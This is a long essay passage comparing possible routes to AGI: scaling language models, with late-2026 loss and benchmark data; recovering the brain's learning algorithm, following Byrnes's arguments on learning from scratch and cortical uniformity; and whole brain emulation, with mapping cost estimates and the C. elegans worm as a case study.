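Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You were certain to be in these rooms after heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 1/100), or 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times likelier before you learn your room number, which cancels the 1 in 100 factor and makes the probability of heads one half.

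Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, since there would then be many more observers like us. Almost no contrary evidence could overturn this conclusion, which some people regard as a defect in the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we have to look for facts that our existence does not guarantee.

Considerable intelligence evolved outside our lineage. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools, as do crows and elephants. This makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce such intelligent animals from ones with simple nervous systems. But it doesn't settle whether the evolution of neurons was itself lucky, or whether the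 step from a crow's intelligence to a person's is harder than it looks.

The timing of our appearance also helps. Suppose that evolution had to pass n steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed before a deadline T, the share that have done so by time t is then

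(t/T)ⁿ

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If it required seven hard steps, only about a fifth of the planets that evolved it would have done so as early as ours ((4.5/5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.22). With 50 steps, the share would be about 0.00002. Under this model, a long series of hard steps is therefore very unlikely, and we can be highly confident that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

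Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, under the Self-Sampling Assumption, evolution still provides perhaps moderate support for the claim that AI is feasible. Trained networks now provide more direct evidence, although they learned from text written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved.

### Scaling laws

Developers would be reluctant to spend heavily on a search if they could not predict what more computing would bring. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss on unseen text falls as a power of the computing, the data and the number of parameters. CoRecursive, a podcast about software, uses their plots to explain why adding more processors worked so well. For computing, C, the simplest form of the law is

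L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

where researchers estimate the constants C₀ and α from smaller training runs. Other versions add a fixed amount for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss, L, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many words, so e^(−L) is the typical probability the model gives to the correct word. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which would lower a loss of 3.00 to 2.67.

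| Computing, relative to the start | Loss | Typical probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22% |

Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing. Under the law, developers therefore get steady returns only if they can keep multiplying their computing, which is why Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computing.

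People can still get better results from the same amount of computing by choosing better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a mistake in how researchers divided a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, which they corrected only in 2022. It also says that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has an advantage over an older type of network called the LSTM, and that this advantage grows with scale. Sutton's rule therefore needs a qualification, because human choices determine how much extra computing helps.

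### Where the route stands in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own record of its models' loss since 2022. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Training a compressor is equivalent to training a predictor, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Pachocki calls this kind of training simpler and "less interpretable" than designing something from scratch.

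The OpenAI figures give the loss (log-perplexity) on computer code held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that later model, the typical probability of the right answer rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. Nobody could have inferred from such a modest change what the later model could do. Yudkowsky pointed out, in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

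In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain analysed the same data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under a power law, the decline should slow, because steady growth in computing reduces the loss by a constant percentage and so by a shrinking amount. Unless the measurements are misleading, OpenAI must have increased its computing unusually fast, improved its methods, or both.

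The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and then applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. That would produce a steep fall followed by a return to a slower pace. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* casts doubt on this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of data. Pachocki thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

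Loss also leaves out much of the recent progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

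The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, covers both stages. The research group Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, a score of about 145, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a year later, about 159. In its November 2026 newsletter, the group gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. That is a gain of about 15 points in eight months, compared with about 14 in the previous twelve. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time that models began to reason at length before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Some of the acceleration may therefore reflect what developers chose to train for.

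Benchmarks can overstate how useful a system is at work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent. This is a large improvement, though the model still failed on most projects.

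In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof by the next day. The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If P and NP differ, as is usually assumed, this conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

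A measurable objective may also have a safety benefit. According to Kaplan, Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Companies would find it harder to agree where to stop if their systems had no comparable measure. However, loss alone would make a poor limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or would use the pause to find better ways of training. Loss is also hard to compare between companies that divide text into units differently.

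### Data, lasting memory and human text

Critics of direct optimisation often point out that a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. This inefficiency makes the route intractable only where data run out. Developers have had enough text and code to get this far, and in mathematics and programming they can generate new problems and check the answers automatically. The objection is stronger for subjects with few records, or where each trial is slow and expensive. Supporters can also cite Clune's argument that evolution was an outer search that made brains efficient learners, and that an artificial outer search could do the same for networks. The comparison with a child also leaves out the evolution that produced the child's brain.

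Deployed models do not usually keep learning as people do, because developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it. The model can still learn from what it reads during a task, much as Clune's networks with fixed weights learned through their changing activity, and it can save notes for later. But the skills it acquires this way do not change its weights. Further training can add new knowledge, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which the network overwrites what it learned before.

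This limit may not be permanent, because researchers have made progress on it. Clune and his colleagues trained a network in which some neurons control how much other parts learn, and it learned 600 tasks in sequence. More recent work uses a language model to rewrite a small collection of documents in many forms, then trains a model on the results, which helps its weights absorb facts from little material. Neither method yet matches an employee's ability to improve over years in a job. Developers can partly compensate by training and releasing new models often, although a new model does not automatically keep what each copy of the old one learned at work.

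The most fundamental objection is that direct optimisation still depends on human intelligence. A language model's training text contains the results of human perception, reasoning and argument, and a network that predicts this text well will pick up many of the patterns behind it. In this sense, the route copies the brain's output but not its workings. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge, so reinforcement learning builds on the human material.

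Language models depend on human writing, but the 2026 proofs show that they can do more than repeat it, since no text contained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Self-play had already shown that, in a game with clear rules, a program can discover strategies nobody taught it. Still, the success of language models is weak evidence for Clune's hope that a search could produce general intelligence without human data. Builders of AGI do not need to settle that question while human writing is available to train on.

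## The case for recovering the brain's learning algorithm

Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created one together. Steven Byrnes uses this example in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) to show that the brain learns differently from a language model, which would not start producing grammar if its training data contained none. He believes that the brain's method is also much more powerful, and that researchers could use it without understanding most of what brains do.

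People already build trained AI without being able to explain most of what it has learned, and they could build brain-like AGI the same way. Researchers would need to know only the rule that changes connections, the layout it operates on, and the signals that determine what the brain learns.

The brain's complicated construction may therefore matter less than it seems. In an earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes separates what useful thing a circuit does from how it does it. Lobsters and crabs have a cluster of about 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that generates a rhythm. Neuroscientists have its wiring diagram and decades of research on it, yet they still cannot fully explain how it works. An engineer who needs a rhythm can produce one with a line of code. Byrnes is much less confident that this holds for instincts,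 since one response might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in another 499, with no simple explanation of why it evolved.

However, a rhythm is easy to recognise, and nobody can yet describe what the cortex computes as precisely. Researchers therefore have to discover the function as well as the mechanism of the cortex, which is the most important case.

### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum and a few other regions, which together make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, learn from scratch. Their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning during its life. A neural network with random starting weights and a memory that starts out empty both learn from scratch in this sense. Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly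 the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the steering subsystem. It contains innate reactions and supplies the drives and rewards that guide the learning.

Learning from scratch differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate, because genes still determine the learning algorithm and the broad layout of the connections. It also requires more than plasticity. An instinctive circuit can adjust itself in a limited way without learning from scratch, much as a program can change a stored value by adding one to a counter.

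Byrnes's evidence includes data on newborns and the observation that some brain regions appear to scatter incoming signals through random connections. If the connections are random, the regions that receive the signals cannot innately know what each one means, so they have to learn it.

He also offers an explanation for why mammals have two visual systems, an arrangement that looks like poor design. A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a diving bird. Genes could not easily link this reaction to the neurons in the visual cortex that represent birds, since learning determines which neurons those are. The reaction instead uses the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the brainstem that can work before the visual cortex has learned to recognise birds.

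The comparison with a network is inexact because a brain grows and learns at the same time, whereas a programmer sets a network's weights at random before training starts. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and help to organise the visual pathways. The cortex is never complete but untrained, so the line between innate and learned depends partly on which point in development one treats as the start of learning.

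Byrnes says he isn't sure whether his view that the cortex learns from scratch is mainstream. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly endorses it, and Jeff Hawkins, who has written popular books on the cortex, holds a similar view. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the mind contains many specialised modules shaped by evolution. If they are right, someone copying human intelligence would have to recover the contents of those modules as well as a learning rule.

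### Cortical uniformity

The cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, yet its tissue looks much the same everywhere. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all these units run the same basic algorithm, and that a region becomes visual or auditory because of the signals it receives. If he was right, researchers need to find one algorithm instead of hundreds.

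An experiment on ferrets supports this. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur (2000) redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway on one side of the brain. When the ferrets were adults, the researchers used the normal side to train them to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When shown a light that could reach only the rewired side, the ferrets usually went to the light spout. Tissue that normally handles sound had learned to process visual signals, although the resulting vision was less sharp than normal.

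Few people believe that the cortex is literally uniform, since its regions differ in layer thickness, cell density and connections with other regions. Byrnes accepts these differences and compares them to the settings and layout that a programmer chooses for a network. The rewired ferrets' poorer vision is consistent with this weaker claim of uniformity. But much of the difficulty might lie in finding the right settings and layout, because a network with a sound learning rule and a bad layout may learn very little.

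Byrnes also thinks a piece of human cortex does much the same calculation as a piece of rat cortex, or as the equivalent tissue in a bird. The forebrain regions he considers responsible for most learning make up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. He infers that flexible intelligence requires a very large learning system. The figures suggest that size matters, but they would be the same if evolution had filled the larger forebrains with specialised modules.

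### The signals that guide learning

A learning algorithm also needs a training signal. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and have most to learn from neuroscience about the third.

The brain's training signals can be elaborate. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song, then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or further from it, and this feedback is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre.

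Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if most of the cortex is a general learner built by repeating a few parts, and the steering subsystem contains many special-purpose circuits. The evidence is indirect, because counting cell types does not show what the cells compute.

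A machine would not need all these circuits to be intelligent, so engineers could leave out those for hunger and the fear of spiders. Byrnes suggests that a drive for curiosity might be enough, perhaps with another that directs attention to human speech and activity, though the choice of drives would matter a great deal for safety.

Marblestone and Byrnes agree on how the brain divides into two parts but disagree about what AI lacks. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have already mastered learning rules. If he is right, the brain's main contribution would be better objectives, which direct optimisation could use with its existing networks. Byrnes expects the brain to yield a new learning algorithm, and his case for a separate route to AGI depends on that.

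### The genome argument in numbers

The size of the human genome limits how much of the brain can be innate. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the calculation in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). The genome's three billion base pairs hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, the 750 megabytes mentioned earlier. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. To specify where one connection leads, the genome would have to pick out one neuron in 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A complete list would need

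10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even one bit for each synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would require nearly 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, not a list of its connections. Such rules can be short. "Connect each neuron to a thousand others nearby, chosen at random" is one sentence, but applied to 10¹¹ neurons it produces 10¹⁴ connections. Learning would then have to make those connections useful.

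Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people invented farming, computers and rockets all with the same brain design. None of these resembles the tasks our ancestors faced on the savannah. He concludes that human intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", because an algorithm made of tricks for particular tasks would not have worked on so many new ones.

It isn't clear how simple this core would have to be. The genome's 750 megabytes would fill nearly 19 million lines of program code at 40 characters a line. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the figure must be lower, but nobody knows by how much. For comparison, a programmer can write the core of a language model and its training procedure in a few hundred lines.

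The genome argument limits how long the brain's learning algorithm can be, but even a short program can be extremely hard to find or understand. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long the simplest kinds of computer program can run before stopping. Programs with five internal states take fewer than 50 bits to write down, but researchers did not prove until 2024 that the longest run among those that stop is 47,176,870 steps. Byrnes himself used this problem, while it was still unsolved, as an example of simple parts behaving in inscrutable ways.

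Zador used the same numbers to argue for more innate structure than Byrnes expects in the cortex. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, which leaves them little time to learn. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules that evolution has compressed into the genome, and that AI researchers should pay more attention to innate wiring and less to learning. In 2024 he, Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov tested a version of this idea by compressing the weights of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude into a small "genome", then using it to generate new networks. The new networks could perform almost as well as the originals without any training, so a genome too small to list the connections can still pass on a good deal of skill.

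Byrnes can accept that colts and spiders have innate abilities, because he assigns such abilities to the steering subsystem or its equivalent. The dispute is about the cortex, and the size of the genome does not settle it. Experiments like the one on ferrets are better evidence, since they test what a piece of cortex does when its input changes.

### Data and energy

The brain's efficiency is the best evidence that learning algorithms could be much better than today's. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, limited entrants to 100 million words because a child hears no more than about that many by the age of 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the BabyLM limit.

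Part of the gap might come from size, because large networks learn more from each example and the brain has far more synapses than most models have weights. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this effect in their 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. They found that a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, has a loss of about

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their computing between size and data in the best way, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so its data term could be 1.82 times larger without raising the loss. It could then manage with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. A reader of *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point, putting the whole gap at three to six orders of magnitude and the saving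 from larger models at about one.

Children also learn from far more than words. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Over the 16,000 hours that a child is awake before the age of four, that is about 70 terabytes from one eye, slightly more than the text of 15 trillion tokens, so the gap disappears when measured in bytes. But much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that blind or deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be impossible if sensory bandwidth were crucial. The essay also argues that choosing what to explore probably does not explain why children learn faster, because their choices do not look especially informative.

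Some comparisons exaggerate the human advantage. People often say that a teenager learns to drive in 30 hours, while self-driving cars need vast amounts of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that the teenager has already had nearly two decades of training in seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Byrnes accepts this about driving. The objection does not apply to the comparison of words, which already counts everything a child has heard since birth.

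The brain also uses far less energy than large AI systems. *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (James DiCarlo, MIT, 2018) puts the brain's power at 20 watts and that of Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!*, at 20,000. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Over its first 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours of chip time, on chips that each draw up to 700 watts. At full power, that comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, some 6,000 times what the brain uses in those 20 years.

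Developers train a model once, though, and can then run millions of copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. AGI also doesn't need to match the brain's energy efficiency to be useful. In a comment on his earlier essay, Byrnes estimates that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. Such a machine would draw 200 kilowatts, which would cost $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

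The brain is proof that learning is possible with much less data and energy than current AI systems use. It is less certain how much of this efficiency comes from a better algorithm, because evolution may have supplied useful innate structure and neurons are very different hardware from chips.

### What Byrnes expects from the algorithm

Byrnes thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that the brain's algorithm could on very little hardware. He guesses that a machine with human abilities and speed could run on one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computing developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in about 23 days, which is close to his estimate of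 a couple of weeks.

Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. Imitating human text gives language models knowledge quickly, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would start with nothing and would be unimpressive for a long time. He expects that once it reached human understanding, it would surpass that level with little further work, perhaps no more than 30 person-years of research.

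The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a problem for the first half of this comparison, because they show that the limit of language models is at least not where Byrnes's argument would suggest. He allows that further training can add something to imitation, but he predicted that this would not be enough. His example of what language models would never do was to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, which is a much longer and less well-defined task than a proof.

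In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader disputes the second half. The reader argues that language models also have a simple core, which somebody could explain in a 30-page guide, but took years of research to develop. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient, and developers would combine them with language models and run them on large clusters long before anyone could train one on a gaming graphics card. The reader estimates that even AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human player's level to a strongly superhuman one. These are good reasons to doubt that progress would be so sudden, but not to doubt that the algorithm exists.

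### Supporters and investors

In 2018, DiCarlo presented the choice of route as a race, asking whether reverse engineering would "continue to provide a faster and safer route" than engineering that ignores the brain. As evidence for speed, he cited computer vision, where networks with brain-like layers had progressed rapidly since 2012, but he gave no argument for safety.

His article also lets us test the prediction about speed, because it listed abilities that no artificial system then had, including using language to communicate, writing poetry and creating mathematics. Language models have since acquired all of these, using the transformer, which Marblestone describes as owing little to the brain. Engineers who ignored neuroscience therefore produced those abilities first.

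Investors have nevertheless put large sums into alternatives to current language models. The alternative most clearly based on the brain is Flourish, founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. It has reportedly raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Flourish is setting up a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study, among other things, cortical columns, the repeating structures in which Mountcastle located the common algorithm. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, the long-term aim is to find that algorithm and build AI that needs a tiny fraction of today's computing. The company expects a breakthrough within five years.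 Before then, it plans to release a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it.

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory, is pursuing efficiency more than imitation of the brain. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised $1 billion in October 2026, when it had no product. Its founders want to train models with less data and computing because they expect demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both data and chips. Their work so far includes rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips. If the company succeeds this way, it will have narrowed the efficiency gap between machines and brains without recovering anything from biology.

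### Why nobody has found the algorithm yet

The main objection to this route is that it has not yet succeeded. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. They have produced dozens of contradictory theories of what its layers do, and the simulations based on these theories are toy models with no practical use. A correct and complete theory would be easy to recognise, because a program based on it could learn to see, talk and reason.

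Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. Nobody put wheels on suitcases until long after both were common, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided a clear framework. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. He argues that this difficulty did not show that the proof would be long or complicated.

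These examples show that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have a simple answer, but not that a long failure makes a simple answer likely. The Riemann hypothesis has also become an awkward example for him, because a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. If AI can solve a problem that people had worked on for more than 160 years, it might also find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's before neuroscientists understand the cortex.

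Unlike the study of brains, a search for learning algorithms lets researchers test each candidate by training a network and measuring the result. An automated system could run many such tests, whereas experiments on living tissue are slow. The search also need not find the brain's own algorithm, since any equally effective one would do. But small tests can mislead. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like learner looks unimpressive until late in its development, an automated search that selects for early scores might discard it.

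Developers of language models may also remove the brain's advantages one at a time. The most disputed case is lasting memory. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model cannot learn how to keep learning by imitating people. A reader replied by citing Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method from Sakana AI that turns a document into a small set of additional weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a similar split in the industry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle, while the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Current methods still don't let models improve at a job as well as people do.

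In 2025, Byrnes responded to the suggestion that AI agents will discover the algorithm first by saying that he expected language models to remain useful research tools, like a programming library or a search engine, and not to become independent researchers. The proofs of 2026 have made that harder to defend. He also says it would make little difference to him if agents did find the algorithm first, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after somebody finds it. But it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding which research to fund, because direct optimisation would have reached the algorithm without the neuroscience, even though the result would still count as brain-like AGI by Byrnes's broad definition.

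## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation might reproduce human intelligence even if neuroscientists search for decades without finding the brain's learning algorithm, because an accurate copy would contain it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued this since his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, and he compares it with running old software. If a company depends on a program that nobody there understands, written for a computer that is no longer made, a programmer can write an emulator, which makes a new computer carry out each of the old machine's instructions. The company can then run the program unchanged, without having to work out what it does and rewrite it.

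Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar claim about brains in their 2008 roadmap. They argued that an emulation needs a database of low-level facts about one brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, but that nobody has to know what any circuit is for. The approach depends on what they call scale separation, which means that a model can leave out detail below a certain level. An emulator of the old processor, for example, can ignore individual electrons because the result of an instruction does not depend on them.

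The simulated MOS 6502 processor is a copy of this kind, since it ran video games even though Jonas and Kording's methods could not reveal how it worked. But the enthusiasts who traced its circuit already knew how a transistor behaves, and the connections between transistors stay fixed during a game. Copying a brain also requires an accurate account of the parts, even without a theory of the whole. That account is harder to get for neurons, because they come in many types, most of them poorly measured, and their connections change with use.

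### From tissue to program

The usual plan for an emulation has nine steps.

1. Researchers record neurons in living animals, to help set the model's parameters and to check it later.
2. They preserve a brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
3. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, or swell it with a gel so that small details become larger.
4. They image all of it under microscopes.
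5. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes, which is known as proofreading.
6. Researchers assign properties to the cells and connections, such as whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.
7. A computer simulates the resulting network.
8. Programmers connect the network to a simulated or robotic body, which supplies its senses and carries out its movements.
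9. Researchers compare the copy with the animal, ideally after silencing the same neurons in both.

Recording neural activity is among the least developed of the techniques that brain emulation needs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons, or about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain at speeds too slow to catch single spikes. In mice, researchers have recorded a million neurons at once, twice a second. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calculates that recording all 70 million mouse neurons 200 times a second would yield 14 billion measurements per second, 7,000 times as many as in that experiment. Because tissue scatters light and electrodes damage tissue, full recordings of mammalian brains will probably remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a large brain would have to infer what its neurons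 do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Mapping has advanced faster, partly because dead tissue does not move and researchers can take as long as they like to image it. Light microscopes cannot normally resolve details smaller than about 200 nanometres. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its original width, which lowers the effective limit to about 10 nanometres, enough to follow the thinnest branches of a neuron. Dyes can then show which proteins are present, whereas electron microscopes produce grey images that show the shape of a connection but very little of its chemistry.

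The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the first worm map, but mouse neurons are larger and more branched than those of small animals and cost more to proofread. Schons set targets for the mouse and human brains by assuming that a whole map should cost about $1 billion.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Cost of the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 300 | $16,500 | $5 million |
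| Young zebrafish, recent | 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| Mouse, manual proofreading alone | 70 million | $1,000 | $70 billion |
| Mouse, target | 70 million | $10 | $0.7 billion |
| Human, target | 86 billion | $0.01 | $0.9 billion |

Proofreading accounts for most of the gap, and software is beginning to replace it. Google's PATHFINDER, trained to recognise the shapes of real neurons, cuts the human work about 80-fold. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that a computer can match up the neuron's pieces by colour. Schons thinks the first map of a mouse brain would cost a few hundred million dollars if these methods work at scale. A simple extrapolation to the human brain gives about $100 billion.

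He estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could be built for about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human one for tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. Both estimates assume that researchers first succeed with a fly or a fish, and he says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. His estimate for a complete human emulation is less than he expects the first human map to cost at current prices, so it also assumes that mapping becomes much cheaper. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, also expects fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Its forecast is not independent, because one of the institute's scientists wrote the 2025 report with Schons.

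Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 20 graphics processors (GPUs), and a human brain about 20,000. The processors would spend most of their time moving data and waiting for it. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs, but at 1/120 of natural speed. They had no map of a human brain, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 connections, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

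### Forty years with the worm's map

People who doubt these plans usually point to the worm *C. elegans*. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, and a 1980s chip could already simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, far more than the worm has. Yet nobody has emulated the worm faithfully. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail, together with a body. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a worm does, but it does little else and cannot learn.

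Schons says the problem is a lack of data about how the neurons behave. The worm is harder to record than some larger animals because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body bends into loops that tracking software cannot follow. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict about 20 time steps of neural activity, or less than 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to 180 steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

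The map also leaves things out. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. The worm has more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and no simulation of the worm includes them. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the connections can also differ between individual worms, even those of the same age.

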